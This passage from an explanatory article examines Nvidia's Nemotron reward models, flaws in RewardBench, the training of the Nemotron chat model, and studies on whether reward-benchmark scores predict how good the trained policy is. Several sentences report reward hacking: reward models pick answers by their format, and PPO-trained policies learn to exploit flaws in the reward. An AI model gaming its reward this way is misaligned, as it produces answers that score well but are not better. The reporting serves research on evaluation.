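- **Formatting clues.** In the mathematics items, the correct solutions put the final answer in a box, using a standard typesetting command, while the wrong ones put it after the heading "# Answer". A reward model can choose correctly by recognising the format, without checking any mathematics.
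- **GPT-4's labels.** Part of Chat-Hard favours reward models trained on GPT-4's judgements, as Nvidia had already complained in 2024.
- **Saturation.** The best models now scored above 95, which left little room to improve except by fitting the quirks of the test.

The formatting clue matters most for Nvidia's own result because Reasoning was its model's best category, at 98.1. Nobody has reported how far the model relied on the clue, but on RM-Bench Nvidia measured only 64.3 for mathematics and 57.4 for code. Both benchmarks take their code problems from HumanEvalPack, and a Reasoning score of 98.1 means the model got at least 96% of RewardBench's code items right. RM-Bench's pairs are harder by design, since in some of them the wrong answer has the better style. Still, a drop of almost 40 points on problems from the same source suggests that the original score depended heavily on how RewardBench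 built its pairs.

Nvidia also stood to gain from changing benchmarks. Its researchers switched to RM-Bench and JudgeBench in the paper that introduced its next reward models, which beat the existing leaders on both by about ten points. The researchers' criticisms of RewardBench are still sound, and the benchmark is clearly saturated. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a later reward model, scored 95.1 on it, and Skywork's best model of July 2025 scored 97.8.

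### The successors

For its next models, Nvidia collected HelpSteer3-Preference, which contains 40,476 comparisons, more than four times as many as its predecessor had before filtering. Over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part. Nvidia required them to have relevant degrees for the scientific tasks, work experience for the programming tasks and fluency for the tasks in 13 languages other than English.

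Nvidia trained two conventional reward models on this data, one on the English tasks and one on the multilingual tasks. It also trained generative reward models, which write a critique of an answer before scoring it. In October 2025, Nvidia followed with *Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward-Principle*, which scores how well an answer satisfies a principle the user names, such as correctness. The model judges whether the answer meets the principle, and the score is the strength of "Yes" minus the strength of "No".

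| Nvidia model | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard only | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward (2024) | 70.7 | 48.0 | 66.9 |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward (English tasks) | 79.9 | 71.1 | 73.7 |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward-Multilingual | 82.4 | 80.0 | 69.4 |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward-Principle | 83.6 | 80.5 | 76.3 |
| Generative model, all tasks, one critique | 82.7 | 71.2 | 75.1 |
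| Generative model, all tasks, average of 32 critiques | 84.0 | 72.3 | 78.6 |

The biggest improvement is on the hard comparisons of RM-Bench, where the 2024 model had done worse than chance. The new data explains only part of this improvement. When Wang and colleagues trained a conventional reward model on the old HelpSteer2 preferences, but started from the newer Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, it scored 64.5 on the hard comparisons and 77.3 on RM-Bench overall. That model also skipped the round of training on ratings, so the rest of the improvement could come from either the better starting model or the simpler training.

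A single judgement from a generative model takes over a hundred times as much computation as a conventional score, and averaging 32 critiques multiplies that again. Wang and colleagues therefore consider generative models impractical for reinforcement learning and better suited to small evaluations.

Model size has mattered less than readers might have inferred from the 2024 leaderboard. By July 2025, a conventional reward model from Skywork with 8 billion parameters had scored 92.8 on RM-Bench and 80.0 on JudgeBench in Skywork's own tests, higher than any Nvidia model in the table. It scored 86.5 on the hard comparisons.

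## Did the score carry over into better-trained chat models?

Nvidia released a chat model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, with the reward model to show that the rewards were useful in training. The chat model scored far higher on automatic benchmarks than the model it started from. There is much less evidence that the reward model's high RewardBench score was the reason, and experiments with other reward models suggest that, near the top of the leaderboard, RewardBench scores are only weakly related to how good the trained chat model is.

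### How Nvidia trained the chat model

The policy started as Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the same Meta model from which Nvidia had built the reward model. Wang and colleagues trained it on the prompts of HelpSteer2-Preference with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 1992. For each prompt, the training goes as follows:

1. The policy writes four answers.
2. The reward model scores each of them.
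3. The algorithm subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model.
4. It compares each answer's reward with the mean reward of the other three, then adjusts the policy's weights so that answers above that mean become more likely and answers below it less likely.

The penalty depends on how much likelier the answer has become since training began:

reward = score − β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model)

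Nvidia set the penalty weight β to 0.01. If the policy is 1,000 times as likely as the starting model to write an answer, that answer loses only about 0.07 points, so the penalty matters little until the policy has moved far from the starting model.

The mean of the other three rewards is called a leave-one-out baseline. Suppose the four rewards are −2, −5, −8 and −17:

| Answer | Reward | Mean of the other three | Difference |
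|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | −10 | +8 |
| B | −5 | −9 | +4 |
| C | −8 | −8 | 0 |
| D | −17 | −5 | −12 |

The update makes A and B more likely, with A counting twice as much as B. It makes D less likely, and C has no effect. Without a baseline, the update would make even the best answer less likely, because all four rewards are negative. That would even out over many samples, but slowly and with a lot of noise. The baseline removes much of the noise, and it doesn't bias the average update because an answer's baseline never includes that answer's own reward.

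Now add 10 to every reward, which gives 8, 5, 2 and −7. The mean of the other three also rises by 10 in each row, so the differences are still 8, 4, 0 and −12. In general, for a constant c,

(reward + c) − (mean of the others + c) = reward − mean of the others

This is why the reward model's uncalibrated scores do no harm here. The size of the gaps between scores still matters, because doubling every score would double the gaps and halve the relative weight of the drift penalty.

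Nvidia saved the policy every five steps and released the version from step 95. Training took the equivalent of 64 hours on a machine with eight H100 GPUs.

### Results on automatic benchmarks

Wang and colleagues used three benchmarks, all judged by a version of GPT-4-Turbo. Arena Hard measures how often a model's answers beat those of an early GPT-4 on 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena users, more than half of them about coding. AlpacaEval 2 LC measures how often they beat GPT-4-Turbo's answers on 805 simpler instructions, and corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. In MT-Bench, the judge grades answers from 1 to 10 on 80 questions, each with a follow-up.

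| Model | Arena Hard | AlpacaEval 2 LC | MT-Bench | Mean answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (the start) | 55.7 | 38.1 | 8.22 | 1,729 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct | 85.0 | 57.6 | 8.98 | 2,200 |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 69.3 | 39.3 | 8.49 | 1,665 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 79.2 | 52.4 | 8.81 | 1,620 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 79.3 | 57.5 | 8.74 | 1,752 |

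The model card for Nvidia's *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct* claims first place on all three benchmarks. On AlpacaEval, the model effectively tied with GPT-4o, since it led by only 0.1 points and each score has a standard error of about 1.5. Its gains over the starting model are far too large to be sampling error.

Other abilities hardly changed. The model's score went from 82.2 to 82.4 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 91.6 to 90.9 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On the coding test HumanEval it rose from 80.5 to 83.5, which is five more of the 164 problems. Training doesn't seem to have harmed the model or made it much more capable. Most Arena Hard prompts involve code, yet the model gained 29 points there while solving only five more HumanEval problems. This suggests that much of the improvement lay in how it presented its answers.

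The answers also became about 27% longer. Of the three benchmarks, only AlpacaEval corrects for length, and the researchers thought the extra text was meaningful mainly because the model scored high on it. The extra text clearly helped in their own example, which asked how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". The new model listed the letters one by one and correctly counted three, while the starting model, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all answered two, but this is only one prompt. RLHF does not always make answers longer. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a later Nvidia paper, reports that RLHF made its reasoning models less wordy and repetitive.

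There are other reasons for caution. Wang and colleagues note that people generally consider GPT-4-Turbo weaker than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it may not be able to pick the best of several very good answers. The team also used MT-Bench to choose among saved versions of the chat model, which somewhat inflates that score. The paper reports no safety test of the chat model. The reward model's 95.1 on RewardBench's Safety category can't stand in for one, because it measures how the reward model scores ready-made answers, not what the chat model writes.

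### Human votes on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, users send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. This test is more independent because people judge the answers instead of GPT-4-Turbo, and Nvidia didn't choose the prompts. According to Nvidia, the new model scored 1267 (±7) and ranked ninth as of 24 October 2024.

That was a good result for an open model with 70 billion parameters, but well short of first place. The site also publishes a ranking with style control, which estimates how much length and formatting, such as headings, lists and bold type, affect votes and removes that effect. The model ranked 26th there.

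The drop from 9th to 26th fits later tests, in which the reward model chose a wrong answer with the more appealing style about half the time. A policy trained against such a reward can raise its score by improving its formatting. But the starting model had a style of its own, and Nvidia's card doesn't list that model's ranks, so the votes can't prove that the reward model caused the drop or show how much the training improved the model in voters' judgment. The automatic benchmarks, which Nvidia's card describes as predictive of Chatbot Arena scores, overestimated how well the trained model would do there.

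### How much credit the reward model deserves

Wang and colleagues also trained the same starting model in other ways, and these runs help to separate the reward model's contribution from the algorithm's:

| Training method | Reward model (RewardBench score) | Arena Hard | AlpacaEval 2 LC | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 55.7 | 38.1 | 8.22 |
| REINFORCE | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward (94.1) | 85.0 | 57.6 | 8.98 |
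| PPO | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward (94.1) | 58.6 | 43.8 | 8.74 |
| PPO | Llama3-70B-SteerLM-RM (88.8) | 49.3 | 38.2 | 8.71 |
| DPO | None | 52.9 | 41.0 | 8.74 |

Most early RLHF work used PPO (proximal policy optimization). Where REINFORCE compares an answer with three others, PPO compares it with the prediction of a critic, a second network that learns during training to predict the reward. With the same reward model, PPO raised the Arena Hard score by only 2.9 points, which is within the margin of error, while REINFORCE raised it by 29.3. The researchers suspect that errors in the critic's predictions made PPO less stable. REINFORCE also sampled four times as many answers per step and reached much higher rewards.

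DPO (direct preference optimization) trains the policy on pairs of good and bad answers without a reward model. After DPO training on the same human preferences used for the reward model, the policy scored slightly lower on Arena Hard than it had at the start, though again within the margin of error. The large gain came when a reward model scored the policy's new answers during training and the algorithm used those scores well.

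The comparison between the two PPO runs is the paper's only direct evidence that a better reward model gives a better policy. The older reward model, which Nvidia had trained on the HelpSteer2 ratings, scored 5.3 points lower on RewardBench, and its policy scored 9.3 points lower on Arena Hard. That policy did worse than the model it started from. Nvidia searched for the best settings in the same way for both runs, but they still differed. The new reward model's policy went through two rounds of PPO, while the older one's went through only one because a second round didn't help. The older reward model was also built on Llama 3, whereas the new one and both policies were built on Llama 3.1. Two runs can't show which of these differences mattered. The headline score of 85.0 came from REINFORCE, and the paper reports no REINFORCE run with another reward model to compare it with.

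### Later use in Llama-Nemotron

Nvidia later used the reward model to help train its own family of open reasoning models, as described in *Llama-Nemotron* (2025). The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote several answers to each general prompt, and the team used the reward model to select good ones as training examples. These were a small part of the data, since chat examples made up only 0.12% of 33 million samples. The team also used Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct to answer general prompts without a long chain of reasoning. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote such answers for the other subjects, which made up nearly all of the data.

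Nvidia's second use of the reward model was in RLHF. It trained LN-Super, a 49-billion-parameter model it had derived from Llama 3.3 70B, against the reward model on HelpSteer2 prompts for two rounds of 500 steps. It used RPO, a relative of DPO that accounts for the size of the reward gap between two answers. The Arena Hard score rose from 69.1 to 88.1, and scores on every other benchmark in the report improved too, except IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. Neither the prompts nor the reward model targeted mathematics, coding or science, and the researchers speculate that RLHF helped the model make better use of knowledge it already had.

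These results show that the reward model could produce large gains with a different policy and an algorithm other than REINFORCE. But these experiments, like the original one, did not compare it with a reward model that scored lower on RewardBench.

### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

That comparison is expensive because it needs several reward models, one fixed training method and people to judge the results. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) carried it out with nine popular reward models, all with high RewardBench scores. The policy model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored them all. For each training pair, the highest-scoring answer was the preferred one, and an answer drawn at random from the ranking was the rejected one. The researchers then used DPO to train one policy for each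 reward model.

From 10 to 16 September 2024, users of Chatbot Arena compared the resulting models without knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes. Each score has a margin of error of 8 to 10 points:

| Reward model behind the policy | Arena score | Change from the untrained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | +38 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | +31 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | +26 |
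| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | +22 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 | +11 |
| None (untrained policy) | 1178 | 0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | −2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | −5 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | −5 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | −6 |

The best policy scored 38 points above the untrained one, which means winning about 55% of votes against it. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the untrained one, though the differences were well within the margin of error. The reward models used to train those four include Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which had led RewardBench that June, and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, the runner-up to Nvidia's new model in October. Across all nine, policies whose reward models ranked higher on RewardBench tended to rank lower in the votes.

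Nine models with similar benchmark scores are too few to show that a high RewardBench score does harm, but RewardBench was no help in choosing among the leading reward models for this purpose. Frick and colleagues note that they tested only one policy and only DPO, which works from a fixed set of answers and gives the policy less opportunity to exploit a faulty reward. Four of the nine researchers had also worked on Athene, the family that ranked highest, although the voting was blind.

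Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward came out two weeks after the voting ended, too late to be included in the experiment. The best predictor of success in the experiment was how often a reward model agreed with people's own votes on Chatbot Arena, especially in its weakest category of prompts. The model later scored 64.2 overall on that test, close to Athene-RM-8B's 64.6. It might therefore have done better than its predecessor, though a single overall score is weak evidence for this.

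### Best-of-N and reinforcement learning

Malik and colleagues studied the same link with RewardBench 2 and found that it depends on how developers use the reward model. For best-of-N sampling, they had Tulu 3 8B SFT, a chat model with 8 billion parameters, write 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. Each of 113 reward models picked one answer per prompt. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its picks was 0.87. These reward models ranged from very poor to very good, which makes a high correlation easier to reach than among the nine that Frick and colleagues studied.

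Reinforcement learning gave a different picture. The researchers trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with PPO against 17 of their own reward models and averaged the results over nine tests. The policy's score before training was 54.1. Their appendix also lists how these reward models did on the original RewardBench:

| Reward models | Original RewardBench | Best-of-N result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|
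| Same origin as the policy, similar prompts (9) | 76.2–85.9 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but with deliberately reversed labels (3) | 21.9–67.9 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Same origin, different prompts (2) | 87.1–88.3 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Different origin: Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (3) | 88.6–89.3 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

A very low score did predict failure, but above a certain level, higher scores did not improve PPO results. In the first group, the reward model with the lowest RewardBench score (76.2) produced the best policy (60.7). The three reward models with a different origin had the highest benchmark scores and the best best-of-N results, but the policies trained with them barely improved on the starting model. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a leading reward model's recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the leading model.

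Nvidia's experiment was favourable on both counts, since the reward model and the policy both came from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and both trained on HelpSteer2 prompts. The reward model might produce a much smaller gain when used to train an unrelated policy, whatever its RewardBench score. A shared origin doesn't guarantee a gain either. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, the policy didn't improve with Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, although both came from the same Llama model.

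### Findings from 2026

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) reports the same gap between the two uses. Three small reward models did about equally well in best-of-N sampling, but when they supplied the reward for PPO, two of the three policies soon got worse because they had learned to exploit flaws in the reward. A larger reward model, rather than people, judged the answers. The gap makes sense because best-of-N only chooses among answers from an unchanged model, while reinforcement learning keeps moving the policy towards whatever scores well.

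Other researchers are looking for benchmarks that better predict training results. *R-Align* (2026) tests generative reward models, which explain their judgements, and reports that their accuracy in picking the better answer was only weakly related to the quality of the models trained with them. A score that also checked whether the explanation was sound predicted that quality much better, with a correlation of 0.947 on HelpSteer3, Nvidia's later preference data. This check can't be applied to Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward because it outputs only a number.

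*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models recognise what an individual user wants. Ma and colleagues compared the ranking of six reward models on this test with the results of best-of-N sampling and PPO on a 0.5-billion-parameter policy. The rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO. They call their benchmark a faithful predictor because earlier personalized benchmarks reached at most 0.14. But with only six models, a rank correlation has to be almost 0.9 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.
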